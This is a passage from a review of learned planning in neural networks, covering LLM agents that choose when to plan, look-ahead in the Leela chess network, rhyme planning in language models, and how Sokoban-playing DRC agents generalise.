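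### Language models that choose when to plan

Language-model agents can write a plan in words before they act. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained a single model to decide at each step whether to write a new plan or continue with the old one, which stays in its input. They define the benefit of a new plan as

$$A_{plan}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_{new}) - V(c_t, p_{old})\right]$$

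where c_t is what the model has in its input and V is the expected future reward under each plan. The model never calculates this quantity. Reinforcement learning is meant to teach it to plan when the benefit exceeds the cost.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that replanning too often can hurt an agent's performance, even apart from the time and computation it takes, because the agent keeps changing its plan. They tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no special training for the game. Its average reward was 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step also used more than three times as much text as planning every four steps. In a separate task of finding a route through a partly hidden network of points, the agent that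 always planned doubled back the most.

Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, since it tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps, and then learned from reward. For comparison, they trained other versions that only produced actions:

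| Training | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reward only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reward | 0.298 | 0.387 |

After both stages, the model that chose when to plan earned about 30% more than the one that never planned. It also scored slightly higher than the larger model's best result while writing 85% less text.

Without the imitation stage, planning lowered the score. This fits Hanna and Corrado's argument that reward can reinforce thinking only if the agent's thoughts already help. Their theory also suggests that the model should stop planning when it doesn't help, but by the end of training it still wrote about 20 times as much text as the model that never planned.

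Researchers found it difficult to set a penalty for planning. When they penalised frequent planning and other unwanted behaviour, early agents often stopped planning entirely, so the researchers removed the penalties. In a later comparison, a penalty for each piece of plan text made plans rarer and shorter but barely changed the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the model had started to plan within its weights. Another possibility is that many of its late plans were unnecessary, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

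The timing also remained imperfect. Based on another language model's ratings, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, leaving about 39% with neither outcome.

### Planners and executors built from language models

Other designers have gone back to separate modules. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) divides the work between a planner and an executor. Paglieri and colleagues describe it as a fixed strategy that always plans, and cite its rigidity as a reason to let the agent decide when to plan.

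In *TodoEvolve*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep planning separate but train a 14-billion-parameter model to design a new planning system for each task. The model writes code that sets how to organise the plan, how to begin it, when to revise it and how to pass instructions to the executor. The rule for returning to planning is still explicit code, but a trained model writes it instead of a programmer.

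In training, the researchers ran pairs of these planning systems and taught the model to prefer the one that gave the right answer. When both did, it learned to prefer the one with the lower value of

$$C \times e^{\,aF \,+\, b(1-S) \,+\, dP/E}$$

Here C is the total cost, F is the number of errors and S measures how smoothly the task ran. P is the cost of planning and E the cost of execution, so the last term penalises systems whose planning cost is high relative to their execution cost. The constants a, b and d set the weight of each term.

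The researchers added this planner to Smolagents, an existing agent framework, with GPT-5-mini as the executor. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research and tool use, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 72.1%. Flash-Searcher, which uses a fixed planning structure, scored 69.1% with the same model, so the gain from designing a system for each task is smaller than the full 16.3-point rise.

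In a separate comparison of eight planning systems, all run with the model Kimi K2, *TodoEvolve* was the most accurate on all three benchmarks. It was also the most or second most expensive on each, even though its training taught it to favour the cheaper of two successful plans. On text-only GAIA questions of medium difficulty, it answered 57% correctly at 2.8 cents per question, while the next most accurate system, JoyAgent, answered 30% correctly at about a tenth of the cost.

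## Look-ahead in chess networks and language models

The DRC plans in a memory laid out like the board it plays on. To find out whether planning depends on that kind of design, researchers have looked for it in *transformers*, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer divides its input into *tokens*, such as words or the squares of a chessboard, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The lists go through a fixed series of layers, in which *attention heads* copy information between tokens. The chess transformers in these studies keep no memory between moves, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single *forward pass*, which is one complete run through the layers.

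### Leela without its search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without the search. This network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It learned to predict the moves that tree search preferred, much as MuZero's policy network does. Scores alone can't show whether such a network plans, so Jenner and colleagues examined its activations.

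They needed positions in which a player has to look ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They discarded every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve those, and every puzzle that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. Counting each side's turn as a separate move, the *target square*, where the piece lands, is g6 for the first and second moves and h4 for the third.

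Sacrifices like this are common in the selected puzzles. The first two moves share a target square in 83% of those puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so the results apply to Leela in sharp tactical positions, not to chess generally.

### Tracing the third move

Jenner and colleagues relied mainly on *activation patching*. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, for instance with one piece added. They picked alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If this lowered the probability Leela gave the correct move, its original choice had depended on information at that square.

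They measured confidence in log odds, where p is the probability Leela gives to the correct first move:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In the example, Leela's decision to move the knight would depend heavily on what it has stored at h4, where the rook lands two moves later.

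This information has to reach g6, because Leela's final score for a move depends only on the squares where the piece starts and lands. An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries it. The head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. Cutting only the connection from the third target square to the first lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

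Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the third move. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 have connections that follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues cut the connections leading out of its target square in the rook heads, except the one to the rook's starting square. Leela could still represent the rook's arrival, but these heads could no longer pass on its effects. They tested this on puzzles with longer lines, where the third move still had consequences to compute. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while cutting connections in the heads for other piece types had little effect. This experiment is the best evidence that Leela evaluates future moves, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires.

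Jenner and colleagues also trained a *bilinear* probe, which compares the activations at two squares. It gives each square y the score

$$h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c$$

where h_y holds the activations at that square, h_{t₁} holds those at the first move's target square, and training sets U, V and c. After layer 12, the highest score fell on the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. Leela had solved all of these puzzles, so the probe might do much worse in positions where Leela hasn't settled on a single line.

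### Longer lines and familiar patterns

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines and then puzzles with two first moves that are about equally good. Patching the fifth move's target square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe also detected the seventh move's target square, though with low accuracy.

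In the puzzles with two good moves, disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Leela therefore seems to compare moves by what follows from them, at least when there are two strong candidates.

The mechanism varied greatly with the type of position. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captured on the first move's target square. When all three moves had different target squares, no single head stood out. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that did not.

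Cruz argues that these are general mechanisms, because L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of target squares whether it occurs early or late in a line. A sceptic could say that Leela has only learned patterns spanning several moves. After millions of games, it might recognise that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to win when a rook can reach h4. Patching h4 would disrupt that recognition even if Leela never worked through the moves.

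Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner and colleagues found no significant direct role for the opponent's moves when those moves had distinct target squares, although probes could decode them. This fits poorly with the view that Leela simulates play in order, since an opponent's reply determines what is possible next. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

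The evidence for planning is stronger in the DRC than in Leela. Researchers have observed routes growing in the DRC and identified the weights that extend them, but nobody has found an equivalent procedure in Leela.

### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it failed. They used a *logit lens*, which applies the network's output stage to activations from an earlier layer to show which move the network would choose at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these, which they call *forgotten puzzles*.

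About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Yet its look-ahead seemed to be working. The third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that improved features such as king safety, and found that the late layers shifted towards safer moves. They then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

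Besides restoring lost solutions, the change let Leela solve about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, but it also caused 129 new failures. Part of the effect may come from making Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because so many of them reward a sacrifice.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's original training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits, so the training objective doesn't explain the failures. They think such positions were probably absent from training, and that a habit suited to ordinary games carried over to them. The final layer did help the full engine on puzzles where Leela's first choice was already correct. Leela can therefore represent a winning continuation, give it some influence and still play something else.

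### Strong chess from stored evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the winning chances estimated by Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples.

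The network divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 intervals and gives each one a probability. The value of a move a in position s is the average

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{128} z_k\,P(z_k \mid s,a)$$

where z_k is the winning chance that interval k stands for. If the network gave 70% to a winning chance of 0.6 and 30% to one of 0.4, the move's value would be 0.54. The program computes this for every legal move and plays the highest. It has no search to examine the opponent's reply.

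| Player | Simulated games ahead when playing? | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, value network only | No | 95.9% | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Yes, 400 simulations | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela | Yes, 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

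Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the transformer can't have memorised most of the answers. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

The transformer had a little help from Stockfish in those games. It sometimes switched between different ways of winning, because its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, however many moves it took. When the transformer and Stockfish both rated all of the transformer's top five moves as almost certain to win, the program played Stockfish's choice. The puzzle scores are therefore a clearer measure of what the network can do alone.

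Whether this is planning depends on the definition. Ruoss and colleagues say that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and relies entirely on good value estimates. The word "amortized" in their title means that Stockfish did the compute-intensive search beforehand and the network learned to approximate the results. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind Leela, similarly describes this kind of training as distilling a search-based algorithm. It is easier to call this planning under Guez and colleagues' behavioural approach.

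Jenner and colleagues raise the possibility that this transformer also looks ahead internally, since its design and strength are similar to Leela's. The scores can't confirm this, because a network could estimate that a position is winning either by working out the next few moves or by combining many learned signs of a good position.

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether extra layers help, as they might if each layer performed another step of a search. Smaller versions of the network, all with the same number of weights, solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. These results don't rule out an internal search, because the deeper networks also had to be narrower. Settling the question would take patching experiments like those on Leela.

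### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

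To trace how the model chose "rabbit", they built a replacement for part of the network out of 30 million *features*. Each is active for a particular kind of content, and many have a meaning people can recognise. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for words rhyming with "it" were active. These activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

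The replacement model only approximates the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the original's activations. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model reworded the line to suit "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the model became more likely to end the line with "green". Making the same change at any other token had no effect. The planned word also influenced words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

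Lindsey and colleagues then added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. One couplet began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and with "green" added, the model continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, but it no longer rhymes. The feature therefore seems to set the word that the line builds toward, whether or not that word fits the rhyme. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because one of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

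The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes choose a rhyme without planning it. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. The experiment shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't measure how often models plan.

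### How common this planning is

Later studies tested more models and distinguished two abilities. *Forward planning* means representing a future word before reaching it. *Backward planning* means choosing the words in between so that they lead to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if it does both. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an", not "a". Some models had features for "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and removing those features changed the output.

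That study appears to be an earlier version of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), so the two don't count as independent evidence. The later paper tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, switch to a new rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test backward planning, the researchers kept the middle of the line that the model had written under this influence, then removed the influence and let the model finish the line. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, those words should have made that rhyme more likely. Instead, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The researchers note that this figure is somewhat inflated, since they used only couplets that the models had already rhymed successfully. They still conclude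 that there was no strong backward planning, as the models had chosen a rhyme but done little to prepare for it in the words before it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive. It tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights on rhyming and answering questions, and reports evidence of both kinds of planning. By adjusting activations before the model reached the planned word, the researchers could change a rhyme or an answer such as "whale". Their methods are much simpler than those of Lindsey and colleagues, so they could test many more models.

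*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a much more negative result for the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Linear probes could read the future rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models, but patching the activations there showed that only Gemma-3-27B used this information. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect, and the choice of rhyme continued to depend on the last word of the first line.

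By contrast, around layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B, the information controlling the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which could restore about 90% of the effect.

The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. *What's the plan?* used steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, sometimes more strongly than normal processing would. If the model responds, that shows it can use a rhyme placed in its activations. Patching substitutes activations that the model itself produced from another text, so it better tests whether the model normally uses them. Many models may therefore be able to follow a planned rhyme without usually relying on one.

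Even the best example shows less planning than the DRC does. The features at the line break represent one or two possible endings rather than a sequence of actions, and the plan covers a single line of verse. The experiments also don't show that the model compares "rabbit" and "habit" by predicting what line each would produce. By Bush and colleagues' definition, choosing a goal and writing towards it is only part of planning.

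### Plans written out as text

A language model can plan much further ahead if it writes its reasoning down. Every token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so it can propose a step, detect a problem and try another. The same network plans and acts, and it keeps its intermediate steps in its own output. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish this "thinking out loud" from the model's computation within a forward pass.

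The fixed number of layers in a language model limits how much it can plan in a single pass. Writing out its reasoning removes this limit, because a thousand tokens give the model a thousand passes. The written plan is in ordinary words, so the same network can use it directly. People can read it too, but they can't assume that it matches the computation behind the answer. Reasoning models usually switch from planning to acting by writing a marker, and training can teach them when to write it.

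A model first has to learn what useful planning looks like in text, and one way to teach it is to show it records of a search. In "Beyond A*", Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate A* search on mazes and small Sokoban levels. The training text listed each position A* considered and its estimated cost, then gave the solution.

The small Sokoban level from the first section shows what such a record adds. Suppose A* ranks positions by the number of moves so far plus the box's distance from its target. The careless downward push scores 1 + 1 = 2, while stepping left scores 1 + 2 = 3. A* therefore examines the push first, finds no way to finish from there and eventually returns to the step left. A model trained on the full record would have this mistake and the recovery from it in its training data, as well as the six correct moves that make up the solution.

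Imitating A* would at best make the transformer a slower copy of an existing program. Lehnert and colleagues therefore had it generate several searches for each problem and trained it again on short ones that ended in an optimal solution. This further training changed the search procedure it had learned from the hand-coded A* program. The resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of unseen Sokoban levels, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than that program.

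In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two models to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. To make 31 from 4, 6 and 7, a player might try 6 × 7 = 42, see that subtracting 4 gives 38, go back, and find 4 × 6 + 7. One model learned from whole searches, including dead ends, and the other only from correct solutions. The first was about 25 percentage points more accurate. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it also solved 36% of the problems it had previously failed.

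Searchformer and Stream of Search both learned from examples of searching, so their planning is learned but not emergent in Bush and colleagues' sense. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used no such examples. They rewarded a pretrained language model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. They did not specifically reward it for checking its work or reconsidering.

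During training, the model R1-Zero wrote longer reasoning and increasingly went back over its steps and tried other methods. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 16% to over 70%. This self-correction is emergent in Bush and colleagues' sense. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including examples of people working through problems and correcting themselves. So it began this training with the kind of useful thoughts that Hanna and Corrado's theory requires.

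Sandmann and colleagues compare this kind of training to Leela's. A reasoning model tries many chains of thought, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce more of the ones that succeed, much as Leela's policy network learns from the moves that tree search ranks highly. The comparison is loose, because tree search keeps an explicit record of the alternatives, while R1-Zero has only the text it has written. If R1-Zero doesn't write down an alternative, it can only evaluate it in its activations, where there is much less evidence of planning.

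## How far learned planning generalises

A network that has learned to plan may plan well only on problems like those it was trained on. Its performance on unfamiliar problems is also evidence about what it learned, because stored responses should fail sooner on them than a procedure for working out new responses. The evidence that learned planning generalises is strong for new levels of a familiar kind, mixed for larger or harder levels, and limited for other games.

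### New levels of a familiar kind

The DRC normally trains on 900,000 Sokoban levels. With so many, it might solve a new level by treating it like one it has already seen. Guez and colleagues therefore trained networks on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels, which the networks replayed many times. They compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per step, and measured how much worse each did on new levels:

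$$\text{generalisation gap} = \text{share of training levels solved} - \text{share of new levels solved}$$

With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). The same experiment in Boxworld gave very similar results.

The classical view of overfitting predicts the opposite, because a larger network has more room to memorise its training levels. But the two networks differ more in computation than in size. DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more weights, out of well over a million, and does about three times as much computation. The extra computation lets it extend a route by several squares before it has to move, using the same weights on every level. DRC(1,1) chooses each move after a single pass, so it may depend more on clues that happen to work in its training levels. This explanation fits Guez and colleagues' view that architecture and data matter more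 for generalisation than the number of weights, but they didn't test it directly.

Guez and colleagues trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, so that a larger network could not gain an advantage by solving more levels during training and learning from better experience. The networks made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) still did better on new levels. This makes it less likely that it did better because of better training experience.

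With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues think this is because an agent learns little from a level it never solves, and a small set may have too few easy levels to prepare it for harder ones. Variety therefore seems to help an agent learn to plan, as well as keeping it from memorising levels.

A learned planner can fail even on familiar problems if its input is too noisy. None of the DN-2 agents planned successfully with 20% sensor noise, although all of them did with 5%.

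### From four boxes to seven

Guez and colleagues also trained networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, on boards of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% and still solved more than 90% of levels, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5% and fell below 80%. Weber and colleagues had reported a 34% loss for I2A, the agent that simulates futures with a learned world model.

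Some loss is inevitable, because each extra box is another chance to fail. If a network solves 99% of four-box levels, and every box is equally likely to go wrong regardless of the others, it should solve

$$0.99^{7/4} = 98.3\%$$

of seven-box levels. DRC(3,3) lost more than this, which is unsurprising because boxes get in each other's way, but the difference was small. An agent that starts at 90% should lose about 7 percentage points by the same calculation, so I2A's loss of 34% was much larger than the extra chances to fail would explain.

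The DRC's way of planning probably explains much of its success here. It extends a separate route for each box, using the same weights at every square, so three more boxes don't require it to learn anything new. Bush and colleagues found examples of the network forming its usual square-by-square plans on boards with extra boxes and targets. I2A, by contrast, had to condense whole simulated boards and looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, however long the solution was.

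Adding boxes makes a level more crowded but doesn't necessarily make the routes much longer. Longer routes were a more serious problem than extra boxes.

### A 40-by-40 board

The unmodified DRC can't play on a larger board. Its last few layers have a separate weight for each number the memory holds at each square of a 10-by-10 board, so they can't accept input from a board of any other size. The rest of the network applies the same filters at every square and needs no change. For tests on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last few layers with a 135-weight probe that reads the next move from the memory. The probe predicted the original network's move with 77.9% accuracy.

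*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the DRC solved a level made of long zigzag alleys on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on anything larger. It also solved the 20-by-20 level in which it had backed out of a dead end, but not the same layout enlarged to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It failed on the larger boards because the activations in its path channels weakened with each square added to a planned route and faded out after about 10 to 15 squares.

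The researchers then multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. With this one change, the network solved the 40-by-40 level and zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix attributes the solution to 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

A toy calculation shows why the factor has to be about right. Suppose that an activation of 1 at the start of a route keeps 80% of its strength with each square:

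| Kernels multiplied by | Strength kept per square | After 10 squares | After 30 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 3.1 | 30 |

With the original kernels, almost none of the signal reaches the thirtieth square. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 extends the range, but the signal still fades, and the real network also failed again on much larger boards. At 1.4, the signal grows as it travels. The real network caps its activations, so they can't grow as large as 30, but a wrong route may stay so strongly active that the negative signal from a wall can't erase it. In the experiment at 1.4, the network couldn't get out of its loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

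So the DRC learned a procedure that works beyond the boards it trained on. If it had only memorised arrangements of boxes and walls, strengthening some of its weights would hardly have let it solve a board with 16 times the area. But the procedure's range depends on the strength of those weights, and training only rewarded the strength that a 10-by-10 board required. A hand-written search can copy a route from one square to the next without loss, whereas the DRC has to keep its activations strong enough to carry a long route and weak enough to abandon a bad one. No single setting is likely to suit boards of every size.

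The evidence comes from a few hand-built layouts, and the researchers chose the factor after seeing the failures. They also tried multiplying all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, and neither worked as well. To cope with larger boards by itself, an agent would need to learn to adjust this strength.

### Recurrent networks in mazes

Mazes allow a simpler test of extrapolation, because researchers can make them larger without adding new kinds of obstacle. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a task with 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes, from 9 by 9 to 13 by 13. A network receives a picture of a maze and must mark the best path from start to finish. It gets credit only if every pixel is right. The networks are given the correct paths during training, so they don't learn from reward.

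A recurrent network can repeat the same computation more times when the maze is larger. Results like those of the dead-end-filling network described earlier led researchers to suppose that such networks learn an algorithm that scales with the size of the problem and converges to the solution.

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that the ability is less dependable than this suggests. They studied recurrent networks and implicit networks, which are designed to update an answer until it stops changing. The networks were prone to *goal misgeneralisation*, which means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs elsewhere.

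Filling dead ends shows how this could happen. In a maze with only one path between any two points, blocking off every dead end leaves exactly the right path. The maze below has a loop instead, with S as the start and G as the goal:

```
#######
#S   G#
# ### #
#     #
#######
```

The top route takes four moves and the bottom route takes eight. Neither contains a dead end, so a network that only fills dead ends would mark both. It would have learned to keep every square that isn't part of a dead end, when the intended goal was to find the shortest path. Good results on larger mazes without loops would not reveal the difference.

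Knutson and colleagues found that more varied training fixed some of the failures but did not make the networks better at extrapolating. The DRC's fading routes suggest one possible reason. More varied 10-by-10 levels would give the network more situations to learn from, but they wouldn't necessarily require a signal to travel 40 squares.

Running a network for longer doesn't always help, since too many thinking steps slightly lowered the DRC's score even on boards of the usual size.

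### Other networks that play Sokoban

Bush and colleagues repeated their analysis on two DRCs with different shapes, each trained for 100 million steps. DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per step, solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once per step, solved 94.2%. They could decode future moves from both with probes, the decoded plans became more accurate during thinking steps, and changing the plans altered what the agents did. Planning in the DRC therefore doesn't depend on running the layers several times per step.

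Five extra thinking steps let DRC(9,1) solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9) gained only 0.8%, although its decoded plan also improved, so a more accurate plan doesn't always lead to many more solved levels.

They also examined a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. This is a harder case because a ResNet has no memory and must work out its plan again at every step. Probes for the boxes' routes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own path until about the sixteenth. This order suggests that the ResNet plans the boxes' routes before its own path, much as the DRC seems to. In examples, routes grew from both boxes and targets, and sometimes changed after heading for an unsuitable target. The network had a successful plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels shown.

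Interventions on the ResNet worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a plan early and then refines it, so an early change has the most effect. They had to add four times the usual probe weights, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

The ResNet suggests that planning doesn't require recurrence, but its layers are laid out like the board, just as the DRC's memory is.

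### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on a second game, Mini PacMan. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and a power pill lets it eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns. Using probes, they found little sign of the agent approach direction that had worked well in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps.

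The predicted squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or a ghost the agent could eat. The agent changed large parts of these paths as it played and seemed to consider several at once. A shorter horizon makes sense in this game because the ghosts' movements would soon make a plan for the whole episode out of date.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. The researchers settled on 16 steps only after their original concept failed, and they couldn't tell whether the network represents the directions of its moves or only the squares. They call the results "very preliminary". They report only probing, with no interventions, so the paths may be forecasts that a probe can extract but the agent doesn't use.

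### Foraging without a map of the board

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that differs more from the DRC. Its recurrent memory is a flat list of 512 numbers, and it sees only a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96 arena, which is new in every episode. To survive, it has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. It earns 0.5 per step while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that drops below half.

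The trained agents first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred food patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more prey, and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without memory did much worse. The arenas were new to the agents and their weights were fixed, so the behaviour generalises to new layouts.

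Simmons-Edler and colleagues then used linear decoders to predict the agent's position from its memory. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, which the researchers take as evidence of long-range planning without a world model.

However, these agents had an additional training signal. Besides choosing actions, the network had to estimate its current position p relative to where it started, and training reduced the error

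$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

where p̂ is the network's estimate. When the researchers removed this signal, the decoders no longer beat chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The signal asked only for the current position, so it didn't directly teach the network to predict the future. But the position code that the decoders rely on did not emerge from reward alone, which makes the paper's claim that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics" too strong.

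The decoding results may also have a simpler explanation. These agents often went back to their starting point, so an agent far to the east of its start is more likely to move west over the next 50 steps than further east. A decoder could therefore predict the agent's future position from a network that represents only its current position relative to the start, with no plan. To test for a plan, researchers could change the decoded future position and check whether the agent heads for the new place, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban.

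### Does an explicit world model help?

The usual argument for a separate world model is that the rules of a game stay the same when the level changes, so an agent that knows the rules should be able to work out what to do in a situation it has never seen.

Given the exact rules of Sokoban, Levin Tree Search beat the DRC on the hard set even when trained on far fewer levels, though it could also try many positions and discard them before moving.

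A learned model is itself a network that has to generalise. I2A had a learned model, but its performance still fell far more than the DRC's when the number of boxes rose to seven. MuZero's learned model also helped little in the unfamiliar mazes that Hamrick and colleagues tested.

Generalisation seems to depend more on whether the agent's knowledge has the same form as the game's rules. The DRC's extension kernels apply the same rule about pushing at every square, and that rule holds with seven boxes or on a board of any size. A network that predicts the whole next image could be very accurate in training without learning anything as reusable.

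### New goals and new rules

An explicit planner is easier to redirect than a learned one, as V-JEPA 2-AC's goal images showed. A programmer could even give Levin Tree Search the rules of a different puzzle. The search would still use a policy trained on the old puzzle, which might make it slow, but it would simulate each move correctly.

How well a trained DRC adapts depends on whether the change is visible on the board. The board shows where the targets and walls are, so the network can handle new positions for both. It formed new routes when Bush and colleagues added walls in the middle of a level. In Mini PacMan, the agent's decoded paths led to ghosts once the agent could eat them, but it had encountered this change of goal many times in training.

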